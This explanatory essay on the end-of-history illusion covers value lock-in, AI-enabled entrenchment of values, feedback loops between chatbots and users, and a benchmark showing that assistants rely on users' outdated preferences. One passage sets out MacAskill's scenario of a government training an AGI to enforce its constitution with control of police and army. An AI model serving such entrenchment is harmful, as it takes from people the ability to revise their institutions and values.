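Before and after using a model, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, and people 100 years ago, valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". Those who used the 1930 model at first rated today's people 0.80 points lower than people a century ago, but afterwards rated them 0.07 points higher. Among those who used the modern model, the gap barely changed, from −0.61 to −0.54. The difference between the groups was moderate (d = 0.56). The shift came from lower ratings of people in the past rather than higher ratings of people today.

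Participants who talked to the old model and those who talked to GPT-5.5 gave similar answers when asked whether the conversation had made them reconsider their own perspectives and values (d = 0.12, not statistically significant). The old model therefore prompted little or no more reconsideration than the new one, though people in both groups may have reconsidered some of their views. One participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

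The effect may not come from the historical boundary itself. Participants knew that they were talking to a historical model, which also differed from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability. Many asked it about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which they could expect to find its views objectionable. Yakura and colleagues took their last measurements within minutes and did not ask anyone to predict how values would change. For the end-of-history illusion, their experiment suggests only that people can revise their picture of the past without drawing a lesson about themselves.

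### Does past error show that our values will change?

Earlier generations were confident of their values, and later generations rejected some of those values. The lesson would be that although we are confident of our values too, later generations will probably reject some of them.

This is a reasonable prediction about societies, but "our values" could mean a society's values or each person's own. If most change comes from cohort replacement, a woman of 50 can correctly expect to keep her values for life even as her society abandons them. The history of moral change then gives her little reason to doubt that expectation.

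People also tend to choose examples where values changed. They remember slavery and laws against interracial marriage, but seldom list the convictions they share with their great-grandparents. Mastroianni and Dana picked their topics by asking 150 people where opinion had changed, and on most of those topics it had changed less than people thought. So the record gives reason to expect some values to change, but doesn't show which or how many. That expectation also depends on newcomers remaining free to form different views, which they would not be under value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future for a very long time.

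Predicting which values will change requires a theory. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, proposed that an opinion gains ground when generally accepted kinds of argument justify it better than they justify its opposite. They published forecasts up to 2030 and planned to compare those for 2020 with a simple forecast that opinion would not change from 2018. Such forecasts can be tested without judging whether the new opinions are better.

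Calling past generations "confident and wrong" adds that further judgement. Alexander gives the example of an American born in 1940 who learned that morality meant churchgoing and chastity before marriage. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50% and premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%. Someone with different standards could accept the same figures and see no decline, or even see progress.

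People who judge by present standards also see past and future changes differently, even when the changes are the same. Suppose a society's average rating of some value was 2 a century ago, is 4 now and will be 6 a century from now. To people who think 4 is correct, the first change is an improvement and the second a deterioration, although both are two-point increases. Anyone who expects the second change to be an improvement needs a reason to trust the process behind it, such as that people will be better informed or will have noticed inconsistencies in their views. Cohort replacement alone is not such a reason, because the young can differ from the old without having learned anything the old did not know.

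## What does the illusion imply for value lock-in and AI?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but may at some point cool and set (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). His main worry is value lock-in, which EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines as a state in which the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

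MacAskill has since argued for a looser definition. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that rulers might be able to change their values but never do so. He prefers the definition in "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. That paper defines lock-in as the moment after which powerful actors will almost certainly keep to a much smaller range of values than they might have adopted before.

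### How could AI lock values in?

Until now, people who wanted to control the future have died, and they could not choose what the next generation would believe. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could remove both limits. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

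Rulers might also live indefinitely or design their successors. If nobody died, cohort replacement would stop, and if people could choose every newcomer's values, cohort replacement would no longer have to change a society's values. Those values could then change only if individuals changed theirs, so the end-of-history illusion could matter a great deal, though it has little bearing on social change at present.

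Even individuals might stop changing. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that some might make them permanent. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to remain certain of a doctrine regardless of the evidence. That choice would fix what their future self values, so it could do great damage if they wrongly believed they had finished changing. MacAskill's essay does not mention the illusion, so the connection is an inference.

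Lock-in can happen in stages. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, and their values often change anyway. Software doesn't age either, but it changes and "rots". Reloading the original AGI is a partial answer to this objection, since no firm can consult an exact copy of its founder. It works only if the original had the intended goals and whoever holds power keeps consulting it.

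Lock-in could also come about without anyone wanting it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which a language model learns opinions from its users, repeats them to users, and then learns from those users again. People treat the model's answers as independent evidence, although the answers partly consist of their own views, so they count those views twice. In the mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes confident of a false answer whenever

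(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. Everyone keeps collecting sound evidence, but double counting raises confidence faster than the evidence can correct it.

The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of conversations with ChatGPT models. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages narrowed over time among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend also turned downwards at each of three model updates, though some of these results depended on how the researchers measured diversity. They call the evidence preliminary. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also only a rough guide to their values.

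This loop does not require anyone to believe that their values are final. People's views change as they converge, and only then become hard to shift. The illusion might still make people careless about such influence if they assume their values are too settled for a chatbot to affect, but the study did not test this.

### Would people undervalue keeping their options open?

The illusion may encourage deliberate lock-in, because people who expect their values to stay the same will see little point in being able to revise a decision later.

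Suppose a permanent commitment is worth 10 to someone if their values stay the same and 2 if they change, while a revisable one is worth 8 either way. If p is the chance that their values change, the permanent commitment is worth

10 · (1 − p) + 2 · p = 10 − 8p

This is more than 8 only if p is below 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% expects the commitment to be worth 9.2, so they make it. If the chance is really 40%, its expected value is only 6.8, and they should have kept their options open.

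Underestimating the chance of change leads to a wrong choice only if the estimate is below that threshold and the true chance is above it. Someone who puts the chance at 5% when it is really 20% is still right to commit. But the threshold falls as the bad outcome gets worse. If the commitment were worth −90 after a change of values, instead of 2, it would be the right choice only when the chance of change was below 2%. A person who said 1% when the truth was 3% would then choose wrongly. Locking in a civilisation's values could be far worse than any private mistake, so even a slight tendency to underestimate change could matter. The longitudinal studies leave it uncertain whether that tendency is real.

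There is little direct evidence that the illusion affects decisions. Quoidbach and colleagues said it had practical consequences, but their example was how much people would pay for concert tickets, and even that result had other possible explanations.

### Whose values should count?

The example also assumes that the later values are the ones that count when it rates the commitment at 2 after a change of values. By the person's present values, a commitment that still holds after those values change is worth 10. The revisable choice can turn out badly by the present values, because the later self may revise it into something the present self dislikes. Suppose the present self would rate that outcome at 3.

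| | Values stay the same | Values change, judged by later values | Values change, judged by present values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanent commitment | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Revisable commitment | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Someone who judges only by their present values should always make the permanent commitment, and the case for it grows stronger as change becomes more likely. The commitment is better by 2.5 points at a 10% chance of change and by 4 points at a 40% chance. Correcting the illusion would therefore make this person favor lock-in more.

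In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values people should act on when they expect their values to change. In one of his examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Under the usual theory of rational choice, he should act on his beliefs and values, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use the values he has when he signs or those he will have when the payments begin.

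Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. In a later blog post, Pettigrew describes himself as a "corporate entity", a collective of selves with different values. Applied to the table, with a weight of w on the later values and 1 − w on the present ones, this gives

advantage of the permanent commitment = 2 + p · (5 − 13w)

A higher chance of change strengthens the case for committing when w, the weight given to later values, is below 5/13 (about 38%), and weakens it when w is above that. At a 40% chance of change, the revisable choice comes out ahead only if w is above about 77%. Different payoffs would change these percentages, but the answer would still depend on w, and no psychological study can determine what w should be.

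Giving later values all the weight is also a problem, because a change can produce the values used to judge it. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a test that counts a nudge as legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards, but sometimes they approve only because the nudge changed their values. MacAskill describes the same problem on a larger scale, with a dictatorship that designed its citizens to sincerely support it, so that the lock-in is a success by their values.

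### Pledges and value drift

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, face this problem in practice. They call it value drift, the prospect that they will come to care less about the causes they now support. Some bind themselves, for example by publicly pledging a tenth of their income to charity. Others prefer to stay flexible because they may know better later.

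80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good, introduced this audience to the illusion. Its post *We change more than we expect* tells readers that they will probably change more over the next decade than they think. The post draws no career advice from this, and it could support opposite choices. A graduate who believes it might choose a job that keeps many careers open, or might sign a giving pledge before the wish to give fades.

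Someone under the illusion would see no need to bind his future self or future generations. Fernando wants a binding agreement because he foresees that he will change. A colleague who wrongly expects to stay just as generous would see no reason to sign one, and would end up giving the money to his children. Similarly, a ruler who is sure that future generations will agree with him would see no need to bind them.

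History gives some support to this second effect. MacAskill's examples of rulers trying to entrench their values include Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, which killed about 200,000 people, and the persecution of Protestants under Mary I and of Catholics under Elizabeth I. These rulers faced people who already held different values, and they did not take agreement for granted. Such measures would seem unnecessary to someone who expected others to come round to their view, as people did in Rogers, Moore and Norton's surveys.

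People who expect to become wiser also have a good reason to leave important decisions until later. Oleg Urminsky, who helped run the year-long study of students' predictions, says in an article from Chicago Booth, his business school, that people do expect to change but think "the changes will be primarily improvements".

The illusion therefore removes a reason for caution about lock-in, but also a motive for seeking it. The illusion is probably most dangerous when permanence is a side effect of something people want for other reasons. Space settlement, which MacAskill discusses, is an example. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever first receives them could keep them indefinitely, even if those who agreed on the allocation only wanted to avoid a quarrel. People who expected their values to stay the same would have little reason to ask for the allocation to expire.

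### AI assistants and outdated preferences

AI assistants already store what users tell them and rely on it months later. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice that a user's preferences have changed. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. Suppose she then asks whether to aim for her staff's respect or their affection. If the assistant replies with more questions, it fails her by relying on an accurate memory of a preference she no longer has.

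To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences in each of seven surveys. They also named an experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated those six again afterwards. After 17.5% of the 470 events analyzed, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

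That is a lot of movement in two weeks, but the events may not have caused all of it. The estimate includes any shifts that would have occurred anyway, including those from measurement noise. It also depends on the cut-off, since the share is 45.7% for moves of at least two points and 6.6% for moves of at least four. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

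Participants also predicted their own ratings for each later survey. These predictions could show whether people expect too little change. Li and colleagues point out that the predictions allow a direct test of projection bias, but their paper doesn't report how accurate the predictions were. It cites the economists' work on projection bias rather than work on the end-of-history illusion.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. Every question offers five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. If a model's errors were spread evenly, 25% of its wrong answers would be this outdated reply. All 25 models in the main test exceeded that figure, averaging 29.2%. They were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average,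 so most of their difficulty was unrelated to change. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly.

Li and colleagues gave two newer models a separate set of 200 questions, all about changed preferences, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

| Information the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
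| Relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The models often failed to infer the new preference from the event. Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so they were not just losing the evidence in a long history. They did worse when they kept notes, even though they were told to record any preference that had changed. Assistants that rely on a stored profile of the user may therefore miss changes in the user's preferences.

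The obvious remedy is for users to say when they have changed. The illusion should not prevent this, because it concerns future change and people readily report past change. The illusion would matter more when someone gives an AI agent instructions that will run for years, because they would have to foresee that the instructions will need review.

An AI system that helps people imagine their future selves could leave them more convinced that they won't change, if the simulated self has their present ambitions. In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) had young adults chat with an AI simulation of themselves at 60. They felt more connected to their future selves than people in the control groups did. But the system built the older self from the career, family and finances that each participant currently hoped for, with a caveat that life might turn out differently.

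### Leaving room for values to change

MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life is before doing anything irreversible. It might last for centuries. In the meantime, he would protect free speech, encourage political experiments and prevent any one country from becoming dominant. He acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", because humanity would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

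Hanson thinks this paradox is more dangerous than MacAskill realises, because an authority strong enough to limit competition between societies for centuries could also freeze their values. He also doubts that deliberation has changed values much so far. The long reflection doesn't require anyone to predict where the debate will lead, but the illusion still poses a problem for it, because people who think they already know what they will value have little reason to wait.

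Coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would rely on prediction instead. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would then act on it. Later values would count only if people would reach them by learning and thinking, which excludes citizens whom a dictator designed to approve. But the AI would have to predict changes that people cannot foresee in themselves, and people would have to accept conclusions they might not recognise as their own. Those who expect their values to stay the same would probably take an unfamiliar answer as proof that the AI was wrong.

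AI developers face a smaller version of the problem when they write down principles for their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic said it expected to revise the document as its understanding improved. That leaves room for change as long as the company remains willing to make it. MacAskill says of rulers that being able to revise their values doesn't prevent lock-in if they never do it.
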